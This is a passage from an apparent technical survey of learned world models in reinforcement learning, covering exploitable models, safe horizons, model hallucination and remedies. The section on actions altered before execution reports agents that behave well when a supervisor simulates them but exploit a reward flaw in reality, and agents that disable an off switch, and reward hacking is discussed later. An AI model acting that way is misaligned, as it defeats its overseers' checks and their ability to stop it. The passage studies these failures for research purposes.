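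It is also uncertain whether the codes correspond to actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) was, to the author's knowledge, the first formal study of this question. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics* finds that knowing who made each recording can help. At a junction, every driver has the same few actions available, but different drivers choose them in different proportions. These differences can make it possible to distinguish the actions and their effects, although the labels remain arbitrary.

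Background movement causes more trouble, because the training rewards a code for explaining any change in the picture. A code might stand for a passing car, which the robot doesn't control. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026), adding such distractors to the video ruined the codes completely. When the forward model had to predict the next frame without the distractors, the codes became as good as those from clean video. The researchers could render each frame with and without distractors, but ordinary video has no distractor-free version.

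### Actions altered before execution

A supervisor may block a robot's command, or a damaged motor may turn it into a different movement. The action that the agent chose is then not the one that reaches the world. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases by adding one function to a Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

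The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other situations.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the value of executing action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action in the next state. (The immediate reward is undiscounted here, since they count steps from 0.) The algorithms differ in their choice of a′:

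- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa samples an action from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually executed.

Langlois and Everitt compared them in an environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor replaces the real action with "abort", which earns −3. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more. The last column follows from these rewards.

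| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn as if the supervisor did not exist, so the supervisor catches them every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one, so it avoids the real task. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well in simulation and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the safest here despite their low reward, because their behaviour exposes the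 flaw to the supervisor.

Ignoring alterations is not always safer. In another of their tests, an agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. In a test where an off switch could stop the agent, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone, and the other two disabled it. A designer can get the good behaviour in both cases by deciding which action to count as the agent's own. If Q-learning records the chosen action in the whisky test, the random moves become part of the environment, and the algorithm learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the alteration depends on what the policy does in the current state and not on the rest of the policy.

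Engineers who fit a world model must likewise decide whether to log the actions the agent chose or the actions that were executed. Logging chosen actions makes the supervisor part of the modelled world, so a planner can search for ways around the supervisor, and the predictions may fail once the supervisor leaves. Logging executed actions avoids this but can bring back the problem of the two boxes. Suppose a safety driver brakes whenever a child steps out where the car's camera can't see. The car then keeps moving only when the road is clear, and a model fitted to the executed actions will predict that it is always safe to keep moving. If the log holds both actions and marks every override, engineers can treat the car's choices as interventions and the driver's braking as evidence of danger. The log still doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

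## How a policy exploits an imperfect world model

A model fitted to a log can be wrong about untried actions, but some of these errors do no harm, because no plan depends on them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* picks out the harmful ones by comparing policies in pairs. Let V_real(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and V_model(π) its value in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

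V_real(π) > V_real(π′)  and  V_model(π′) > V_model(π)

Reality and the model have the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and differ only in which state follows an action. In the maze, π goes around the wall and π′ tries to go through it. The value of π is 0.478 in both reality and the model, while the value of π′ is 0 in reality and 0.729 in the model, so both inequalities hold.

The result depends on which policies the agent can choose from. If the robot could only go round the wall or stay where it is, the missing wall would not matter, because staying put is worth 0 with or without the wall. The definition also applies when no optimiser searched for the error. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. A model without the pedestrian ranks driving on above stopping, when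 in reality stopping is better.

### Related failures

Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal, but it is caused by the reward function instead of the world model. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) as a case where the true reward function and a proxy for it rank two policies in opposite orders. A robot that hangs a picture of the goal in front of its camera hacks its reward, whereas the robot at the wall has a correct reward function and a wrong world model.

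If a wrong model can reverse the ranking of two policies, so can a wrong reward function. One such function, used in the true environment, rewards each state-action pair according to how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better one. But a wrong reward function can also reverse rankings that a wrong model cannot. For example, if reward depends only on which of two buttons the agent presses, and one policy always presses the first and the other always presses the second, errors about the next state cannot change either policy's value. A reward function that gives more reward for the wrong button still reverses their ranking.

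Compounding error is the growth of a model's mistakes along a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. It can reverse the ranking of values, but in the maze a single wrong prediction is enough to do that. It can also raise or lower all values equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Model exploitation is usually formalised as value overestimation. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe it as a policy whose real return falls short of its imagined return by up to some amount C. A model that added 0.1 to every policy's value would overestimate all of them, but the planner would still choose correctly. Conversely, suppose the model wrongly shows the 7-step route as blocked but correctly shows a 10-step route, worth 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349. The robot then takes the longer route even though the model overestimated nothing. An experiment that finds inflated imagined reward therefore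 hasn't shown that the model ranks a worse policy above a better one.

### Why almost every wrong model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves its main theorem geometrically. A stochastic policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the actions in each state. At each point, the gradient of a value function gives the direction in which value rises fastest. The real environment and the model each have a value function with its own gradient.

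If the arrows point in opposite directions, any step that improves the policy in the model makes it worse in reality. A smaller difference in direction is also enough to create an exploiting pair. Suppose a robot's policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for turning left at each of two junctions. In reality, value rises at a rate of 2 with the first probability and 1 with the second, while in the model the rates are 1 and 2. Raising either probability therefore helps both in reality and in the model. But if the robot raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the policy's value rises by 0.01 in reality and falls by 0.01 in the model. The policies before and after this change form an exploiting pair.

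Avoiding a reversal therefore requires the arrows to line up everywhere. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Because of this, if the arrows line up throughout some small region, they line up across the whole space. The proof then shows that all policies must have the same ranking in the model as in reality.

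The resulting theorem is that if the available policies include even a small region in which every action probability can vary freely, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly, it assigns them all the same value, or they all have the same value in reality. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward is one exception, since the value of its policies does not depend on what happens next.

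The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose value is within some fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, such as those that give one action a probability of at least 99% in every state. Each of these sets contains a small region of the kind the theorem requires.

### A short list of policies

A designer could instead let the agent choose from a finite list of policies, which contains no such region. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite list allows some proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but reverses no pair. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward function gradually into its negative, which would reverse every preference. Values change in proportion to rewards, so the gaps in value between policies shrink smoothly until one closes and two policies tie, before any pair has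 changed places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must differ in more than one way in what they visit. Otherwise, all the gaps could close at once.

The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. It promises that a safe imperfect proxy exists, and any particular proxy can still be unsafe.

Models lack even this guarantee. Transition probabilities cannot be negative, and a policy's value does not change in proportion to them. The paper's counterexample has two rooms and two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 in room A, the blue button gives a reward of 1 in room B, and each run starts in either room with equal probability. The list contains three policies: always press the rewarded button, always press the other one, and always press red. However the buttons affect the robot's location, the first policy earns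 1 at every step, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every possible model therefore ranks the three correctly, and none can mislead the agent here. But a counterpart to the reward theorem would require a safe model with a different ranking, and none exists for this list. The paper leaves open what conditions on a finite list would guarantee such a model.

In the robot's maze, the model ranks the policies in the wrong order even when the list contains only two. A short list has fewer pairs that the model could rank in the wrong order, but the designer still has to know that the model ranks those policies correctly.

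### The safe horizon

A planner may be able to live with small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. The worst-case model error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is no longer than the safe horizon:

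H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For ε = 1, which is the most that an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Worst-case model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead takes a model about a hundred times as accurate.

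The formula rests on the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. The lemma limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value. If the model's rewards are correct, the original limit is γδ/(1−γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this greatly overstates the error over long horizons. The original proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step, and these shares soon add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the probability that the model and reality still have in common, which is at least (1−δ)^t after t steps. Their limit is

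|V_real(π) − V_model(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ))

With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 1,000, the old limit is 9,990, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. The new limit is 909, and no tighter limit is possible because some environments reach it exactly. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent actually stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model gives it a chance δ of dropping into a worthless state at each step.

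The safe horizon comes from adding the model's errors about two policies. In a reversal larger than ε, one policy leads another by more than ε in reality but trails it by more than ε in the model. The model's errors about the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. If the limit on every error is ε or less, no such reversal can occur. Lobel and Parr use a similar sum to show that a planner that picks the best policy in the model loses at most twice the error limit in reality. At δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, that is at most 2 out of a possible 11.

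The maze shows how demanding the condition on δ is, since one untried wall is enough to make the guarantee useless. At the wall, the model assigns probability 1 to the robot reaching the far side, but the robot always stays on the near side. So δ = 1, and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε, however accurate the model is elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the robot's effective horizon is 10, and the guarantee would cover only reversals larger than 9. Models learned in small mazes often have many such errors. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded moves in 10-by-10 mazes, the models predicted about 88% of transitions correctly.

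A model beyond its safe horizon need not be badly exploitable, though. The formula counts steps from 0, so the maze's values become 0.81 and 0.531. The two routes then differ by 0.279 in the model and 0.531 in reality, so the reversal disappears at any tolerance of 0.279 or more. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also compares the formula with actual reversals in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9. A model with δ = 0.81 produced no reversal larger than 0.66, while one with δ = 0.64 produced a reversal of 4.35. In both cases, the formula allowed for a reversal of more than 8. The model with the smaller worst-case error was much more exploitable because its errors fell where they changed the choice between policies.

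The effective horizon is also different from the length of an imagined rollout. An algorithm can stop its rollouts after five steps and still use γ = 0.99, with estimated values accounting for later rewards. Those estimates can introduce their own errors, as they do at edge-of-reach states.

### Does training find the harmful reversals?

The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that the two policies differ enough to matter or that any learning algorithm would ever reach them. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern in practice. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues raise a similar objection about rewards in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability too restrictive because only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. Failing such a test is little evidence of a problem if nearly every useful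 proxy or model fails it.

This objection is right about the theorem, but training selects policies for high imagined value rather than at random, so it favours policies that the model overvalues. Suppose 100 plans are each really worth 0.5, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 0.75. The agent will choose it over another plan that the model correctly values at 0.6, and will get 0.5 instead of 0.6. The more plans the agent compares, the more the model tends to overvalue the one that looks best.

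Researchers have observed this effect since at least 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model (*World Models*, 2018). In the game, monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the agent's score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a very small controller to survive as long as possible in the predicted game.

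In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. No such moves exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought the controller could do this so easily because it received the model's internal memory as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine. They made the model harder to exploit by raising its "temperature", the randomness of its predictions.

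| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two coldest models were no better than chance. The row at 0.10 is the most striking but not the clearest case of exploitation, because at that temperature the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored near the maximum, so the algorithm could learn nothing from the model and did not have to search for a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because the controller had found particular movements that worked only in the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

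The more recent *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) measured how the gap between imagined and real reward develops during training. Khassanov used DreamerV3, a predecessor of the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4, on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The reward was sparse, so real experience contained almost none. Khassanov trained the agent five times with different random seeds, for 500,000 steps each, and compared the average reward in imagined rollouts with the average in the stored real data.

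| Training steps | Imagined reward | Reward in real data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

Imagined reward was about 50 times real reward both at 100,000 steps and at the end, but the absolute gap between them grew fifteenfold in that time. The agent's return in test runs was still below 0.05 at the end. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05. This suggests that the large gap arose where the record contained too few rewards to correct the reward predictor.

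Khassanov also proposes an early warning of the reward gap. During training, the model's forecast of the next latent state moved closer to its estimate after receiving the observation, and this convergence preceded the gap by about 50,000 steps, with a correlation of −0.91. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The experiment covered only one algorithm in one maze. It measured overestimation but did not compare two policies in both the model and the maze, so it did not directly test for a reversal in their ranking.

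*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Kieto trained a policy to control five heroes in a battle game, using only imagined episodes of 1,400 steps in a learned model, and then tested it in real games against the built-in opponent. At first the policy won none of them. After longer training episodes and changes to the reward, it won about a third. Further training repeatedly made its performance collapse. In two runs, it rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates, even though its results in the model steadily improved.

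None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. Imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Real kills and deaths tracked wins closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model predicted too much reward for safely gathering experience points, and the reward penalised deaths.

The model's errors also depended on who was playing. It predicted the right number of tower falls in the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times too many in games played by the final policy. A team must destroy towers to win, so this error favoured the policy. To measure how such errors affected the policy's performance, Kieto froze two versions of the model and trained the same policy further in each. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the early version and 58.2% after training in the version refitted to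 the policy's own games.

These results come from one game and one opponent, and the runs that collapsed had one seed each. Kieto also refitted the model during those runs, so the model was not exactly the same for successive policies. The policy could win from only one side of the map, and the same was true of the supplied opponent when it played itself.

Exploitation does not always ruin a policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, using three seeds and ten test runs for each. The paper suggests that errors had little room to build up because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every real observation. In *HaWMPO* (2026), robot policies trained in a fixed world model improved even though some of its rollouts were hallucinated. On a set of simulated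 manipulation tasks, the starting policy succeeded 48.7% of the time. An earlier method of training in imagination reached 56.8%, and *HaWMPO*, which penalises hallucinated rollouts, reached 63.7%. Training in an imperfect model therefore helped, but the model's errors appear to have limited the improvement.

The experiments answer the objection for policies that train for a long time in a model whose data lack the relevant outcomes, but they do not show that every planner with an imperfect model will find a harmful reversal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues hold that policies in practice exploit a model mainly where data are sparse, and they repair the model there using human judgements of which imagined rollouts look physically realistic.

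### Separate errors in dynamics and reward

The safe horizon assumes that the agent knows the reward function. Timor and colleagues drop this assumption and work out how much each kind of error contributes. Let ε_dyn be the largest error in predicting the next state and ε_rew the largest error in predicting the reward. For deterministic environments they prove that

|V_real(π) − V_model(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1−γ) + K · ε_dyn

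K = γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [ (1−γ) (1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Each caps how much the function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Suppose γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, and L_f and L_π are both 0.5. A reward error of 0.01 then adds at most 0.1 to the gap, and a dynamics error of 0.01 adds at most 0.42. If L_f rises to 0.7, the dynamics error can add up to 2.5. The dynamics error can add more because a wrong next state affects every step that follows, while a wrong reward prediction affects only the step where it occurs.

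The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which excludes many ordinary cases. If nearby states stay equally far apart over time (L_f = 1) and γ = 0.99, the policy's action must change by less than about 0.01 for each unit of change in the state. The condition is even harder to meet near walls. If two robots start at almost the same point, one may hit the end of a wall while the other passes it, so L_f must be large there.

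Timor and colleagues tested the inequality on 525 artificial problems that met its conditions, at least within the region they tested. The inequality held in all of them, but the limit was typically about 65 times the actual gap. In a few problems the limit and the gap were almost equal, so the limit could not be much lower without further assumptions.

They also measured how quickly each kind of error shrinks with more data, in a synthetic environment built from random neural networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward model's error to about 11% of its previous size, but the dynamics model's error only to about 78%. They note that a reward is a single number, while a next state has many components. Reward errors can still do harm. In Khassanov's maze, the real data contained hardly any rewards, so collecting more of the same data would have improved the reward predictor little.

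The type of reward error also matters. Timor and colleagues show that if errors are random and average out to zero, a standard training method still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the noise. But averaging more rollouts doesn't remove a systematic bias. Kieto's model had such a bias, giving too much reward for experience points. Halving that reward, together with some other adjustments, raised the share of real games won from 5.7% to 33.7%.

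### Limits of the theory

The theorem and the safe horizon apply to environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent sees the full state. Most of the agents in these experiments act in environments that do not meet these conditions. The Doom agent sees images that show only part of the game's state, and the AntMaze robot's joints move continuously. Their failures resemble the reversals in the theorem, but the theorem does not predict them.

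The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is harder to extend to an agent that has to rely on its history. The proof depends on writing a policy's value as a ratio of polynomials, which requires a finite number of states. The agent can treat its belief state as the state, which formally restores full observation, but belief states are probability distributions, and there are infinitely many of them. The paper leaves continuous and partially observed environments to future work.

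Engineers also need a value for δ to use the safe horizon, but they cannot compute it without knowing the true environment. They cannot substitute the average error on the recorded data, because a low average does not limit how large the error can be at a wall the robot never tried.

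## Keeping imagined experience close to real experience

Engineers can't check a learned model at every state and action, but they can limit how much a policy's training depends on unchecked predictions. They can choose where imagined rollouts start, how long they run, how often real observations correct them, and which data the model learns from, though each choice removes only some errors.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

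An imagined rollout of a whole task requires the model to be right many times in a row. If the model misplaces 5% of the probability at every step, then by the reasoning behind Lobel and Parr's limit, the guaranteed overlap between the predicted and real distributions is about 77% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 100.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) popularised the now common answer with an algorithm called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones, each of which branches off a recorded run at a randomly chosen real state. Sutton's Dyna is the special case in which the branch is one step long. As *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* points out, the recorded data both determine where the model is accurate and supply the starting points, so every rollout at least begins where the model has data.

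Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how much the branched scheme can overrate a policy. Two of its terms combine, which gives

V_real(π) ≥ V_branch(π) − 2 r_max [ γ^k ε_π / (1−γ)² + k ε_m / (1−γ) ]

Here k is the length of the branch, r_max is the largest reward, ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that gathered the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the states that the current policy reaches. A longer branch shrinks the first term, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but it increases the second, because each imagined step adds model error. One more step is worth taking as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is 7 steps. If the model's error is as large as the change in policy, the best length is zero.

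The first version of the limit from Janner and colleagues was always best with a branch length of zero, because it assumed that the model's error could grow by 2ε_π when the policy changed, which always outweighs the benefit of a longer branch. They then measured how a neural network's error grows as the policy moves away from the data. The error grew more slowly when the network had learned from more data, and if the measured error is low enough, the formula favours a short branch over none. The formula is a guide to the trade-off but gives no useful guarantee. In the example above, the amount subtracted at 7 steps is 16.6, although no policy can have a return above 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

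Janner and colleagues concluded from their experiments that short rollouts and an ensemble are enough to prevent model exploitation. The robot in the maze shows that they are not always enough. Suppose the robot is in a cell it has visited many times, directly in front of the wall. In a one-step branch, the model moves it through the wall to the far side. That cell is also real and well recorded, and its estimated value of 0.81 is correct because it is two steps from the goal. The algorithm bootstraps from that estimate and gives the robot's cell a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, the same wrong value that a full rollout produces. Short branches limit how much error accumulates, but a single wrong step can still carry a correct value back to a cell that has no such connection in reality.

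*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that branching greatly reduces the error in total reward, but that an agent that counted only the rewards inside very short branches would ignore later rewards. MBPO therefore relies on a critic, a network that estimates long-run value, to account for rewards beyond the branch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this arrangement to an economist's model that is valid only near conditions that have already occurred.

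### Refitting the model as the policy changes

As a policy improves, it reaches places that earlier policies did not, where the model has little data. An online learner can collect data there and refit the model. When the maze robot drives at the wall and stays where it is, the log gains a transition that contradicts the model, and the next refit corrects the prediction that the robot would pass through it.

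Refitting removes an error only after the policy has run into it. If the model contains ten other holes that look like good shortcuts, the robot may have to hit ten more walls. Errors that steer the policy away from a place can last longer. If the model wrongly shows a short corridor as blocked, the policy won't send the robot there, so the robot's own data will never correct the mistake.

Data from the policy itself also include failures, which demonstrations often lack. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a model that generates video. They first trained the video model on a large public collection of robot recordings, most of which show successful attempts. Such a model portrays failures unreliably, so a policy that practises in it gets poor information about its own mistakes. They therefore had the policy make 128 real attempts and refitted the video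 model on both the successes and the failures. *WoVR* (2026) refines its video model repeatedly as training changes the policy's behaviour.

Kieto's battle-game experiment is the most direct measurement of what refitting adds. The same policy won more real games after training in a refitted model than after training in an early one. An offline learner can't use this method.

### Correcting the state with each observation

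Between refits, an agent can still use each new observation to correct its estimate of the current state, an operation called filtering. Agents of the Dreamer family, which includes the DreamerV3 agent that Khassanov tested, have two ways to produce that estimate. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, set out the equations:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
with the observation: z_t ~ q(z | h_t, o_t)
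without it: z_t ~ p(z | h_t)

The vector h stores information about the past, and z describes the present. While the agent acts, it uses the first version of z, which incorporates the latest observation. During imagination the agent receives no observations, so it uses the second version and feeds each prediction into the next, which is called open-loop prediction. Training makes the two versions more similar, so the second learns to predict the first.

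Regular observations keep small errors from accumulating. Suppose each movement adds a random error of about 10 cm to a robot's estimate of its position. After 25 movements without a sensor, the typical error is 50 cm. If the robot also measures its position after every movement, using a sensor accurate to 10 cm, and combines each measurement optimally with its estimate, the error settles at about 8 cm.

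Open-loop predictions can go wrong much faster than that. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the actual and predicted rewards start at 0.60 and 0.64. Nine frames later, the actual reward has risen to 1.64 and the predicted reward has fallen to 0.34.

Dreamer agents limit the damage much as MBPO does. They start each imagined rollout from a state inferred from a recorded history that includes observations, and they stop after a modest number of steps. This filtering removes accumulated error about the present but does not correct errors in predicting the future. It also depends on the encoder, the network that turns an observation into z. If the encoder represents the scene incorrectly, each new observation reintroduces the error into the agent's state.

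Language models can have a related weakness. *HalluWorld* (May 2026), a benchmark that compares a model's answers with an explicit reference world, reported that models consistently relied more on what something in the environment told them than on what they had observed directly. In an agent that does this, a direct observation may not correct a false belief.

### Replanning after every real step

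Model predictive control makes a new plan after each new observation. *Dream-MPC* takes five action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each slightly to raise its predicted return. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again, so errors late in a plan matter less.

The small gap between predicted and actual returns on the pendulum task came from a version of the planner that looked 15 steps ahead and had no penalty for uncertainty. Frequent replanning may therefore be enough to keep predicted returns close to actual ones on some tasks, but the comparison covered only that task. In the paper's analysis of a harder task, making a simulated dog run, larger errors in estimated value tended to accompany lower returns. The rank correlation between error and return was −0.74 when the policy acted without a planner and −0.59 with *Dream-MPC*. Replanning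 seems to have reduced the effect of these errors but not eliminated it.

Planning can make a good policy worse. On a button-pressing task, the policy succeeded in every test alone but in only 67% with the planner added. Only three agents were trained, so one bad agent could account for the drop. Still, a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly, so an error in the model can lead it to choose worse actions than the policy would. The paper also found that looking further ahead or optimising harder sometimes reduced performance, and suggests that model error over long horizons may be the reason.

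Replanning doesn't help in the maze, because the model hasn't changed and the new plan leads into the wall again. It also doesn't help when the first action does the harm. A robot that drives off a ledge will observe its position accurately, but too late to use the information.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Refitting, filtering and replanning all work with whatever data are available. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that the main problem is which data the model has seen. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from how the environment behaves.

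To study it, they built a dataset called MMBench2. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, largely following the design of Dreamer 4, and kept ten back. Their model hallucinated in three ways:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze may come out with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from the training data.
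- In action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts almost the same future whatever the agent does. It works as a video generator and is useless as a simulator.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout drifts into something impossible. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang detect the second kind by shuffling the actions among different recordings. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring actions. Xu and colleagues proved that this danger exists for data with too little variety in actions. If a model ignored actions completely and reward depended only on the state, every policy would have the same value in the model. The model would then be unexploitable, because it could not put any pair of policies in the wrong order, but it would also be useless for planning.

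Three signals helped detect hallucination without labelled data: how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its generation, and how much predictions differ between random seeds. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raises all three even when the model is right. On about 9,000 recordings that the model had not trained on, each signal had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.80 in absolute value.

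### Collecting data where coverage is thin

The easiest remedy is to sample the existing data more evenly. The 20 best-covered tasks in MMBench2 supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 worst-covered tasks only 0.7%, so a model that samples frames at random is rarely trained on the worst-covered tasks. Hansen and Wang continued training with equal sampling from every task. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, which corresponds to roughly 18% less squared error. The model also became more sensitive to actions, and all three warning signals fell. These changes are measured against the base model, so the extra training may account for part of the gain.

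Resampling can't add data that the dataset lacks. For the ten unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang used several methods to collect 50 new runs per task, and refitted the model on each collection. Their curiosity method imagines several action sequences, picks the one where the first warning signal is highest and carries it out in the real environment. Like an exploiting policy, it searches for the model's errors, but its purpose is to record what really happens there. The table shows how well a planner then performed with each model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

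| New data for the unseen tasks | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent stands still | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All five collections | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven exploration came close to the experts' results without needing an expert. The first three rows show that adding recordings of an agent that stood still made the model's pictures of the unseen tasks far more accurate, yet the planner did worse than with no new data. A model can improve on average while staying wrong, or becoming more wrong, about the actions a planner needs to compare. The scores come from three test runs per task, so small differences mean little.

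Hansen and Wang call hallucination primarily a problem of coverage. Their experiments support this for a fairly small model in simulation, but don't show whether it holds for models with billions of parameters or for real robots with noisy sensors. More coverage also doesn't solve the problem of hidden causes of recorded actions. In the example of the two boxes, more recordings of the expert would repeat the same misleading pattern.

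Liu and colleagues use ensemble disagreement both to encourage exploration and to filter the imagined rollouts used to train the policy. The agent earns a bonus for going where the ensemble disagrees. During policy training, it discards any imagined rollout in which too many steps show unusually high disagreement for how far ahead they are. In a driving simulator, the agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash severity score was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but about the same per metre travelled.

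### Repairing the model from judgements of realism

Sometimes nobody can collect the missing data safely, but people can still judge whether an imagined rollout is realistic. For example, someone who has never driven the maze robot can see that robots don't pass through walls. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such judgements to correct the model itself. The labeller compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. Labellers have to be asked about realism because, if asked which rollout does the task better, they may well choose the quick route through the wall and reinforce the error.

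The training rule adapts a standard method for learning from preferences. The model's own probabilities take the place of a reward:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a), summed over the steps of rollout σ

P(σ_1 preferred to σ_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ_2) − ℓ(σ_1)))

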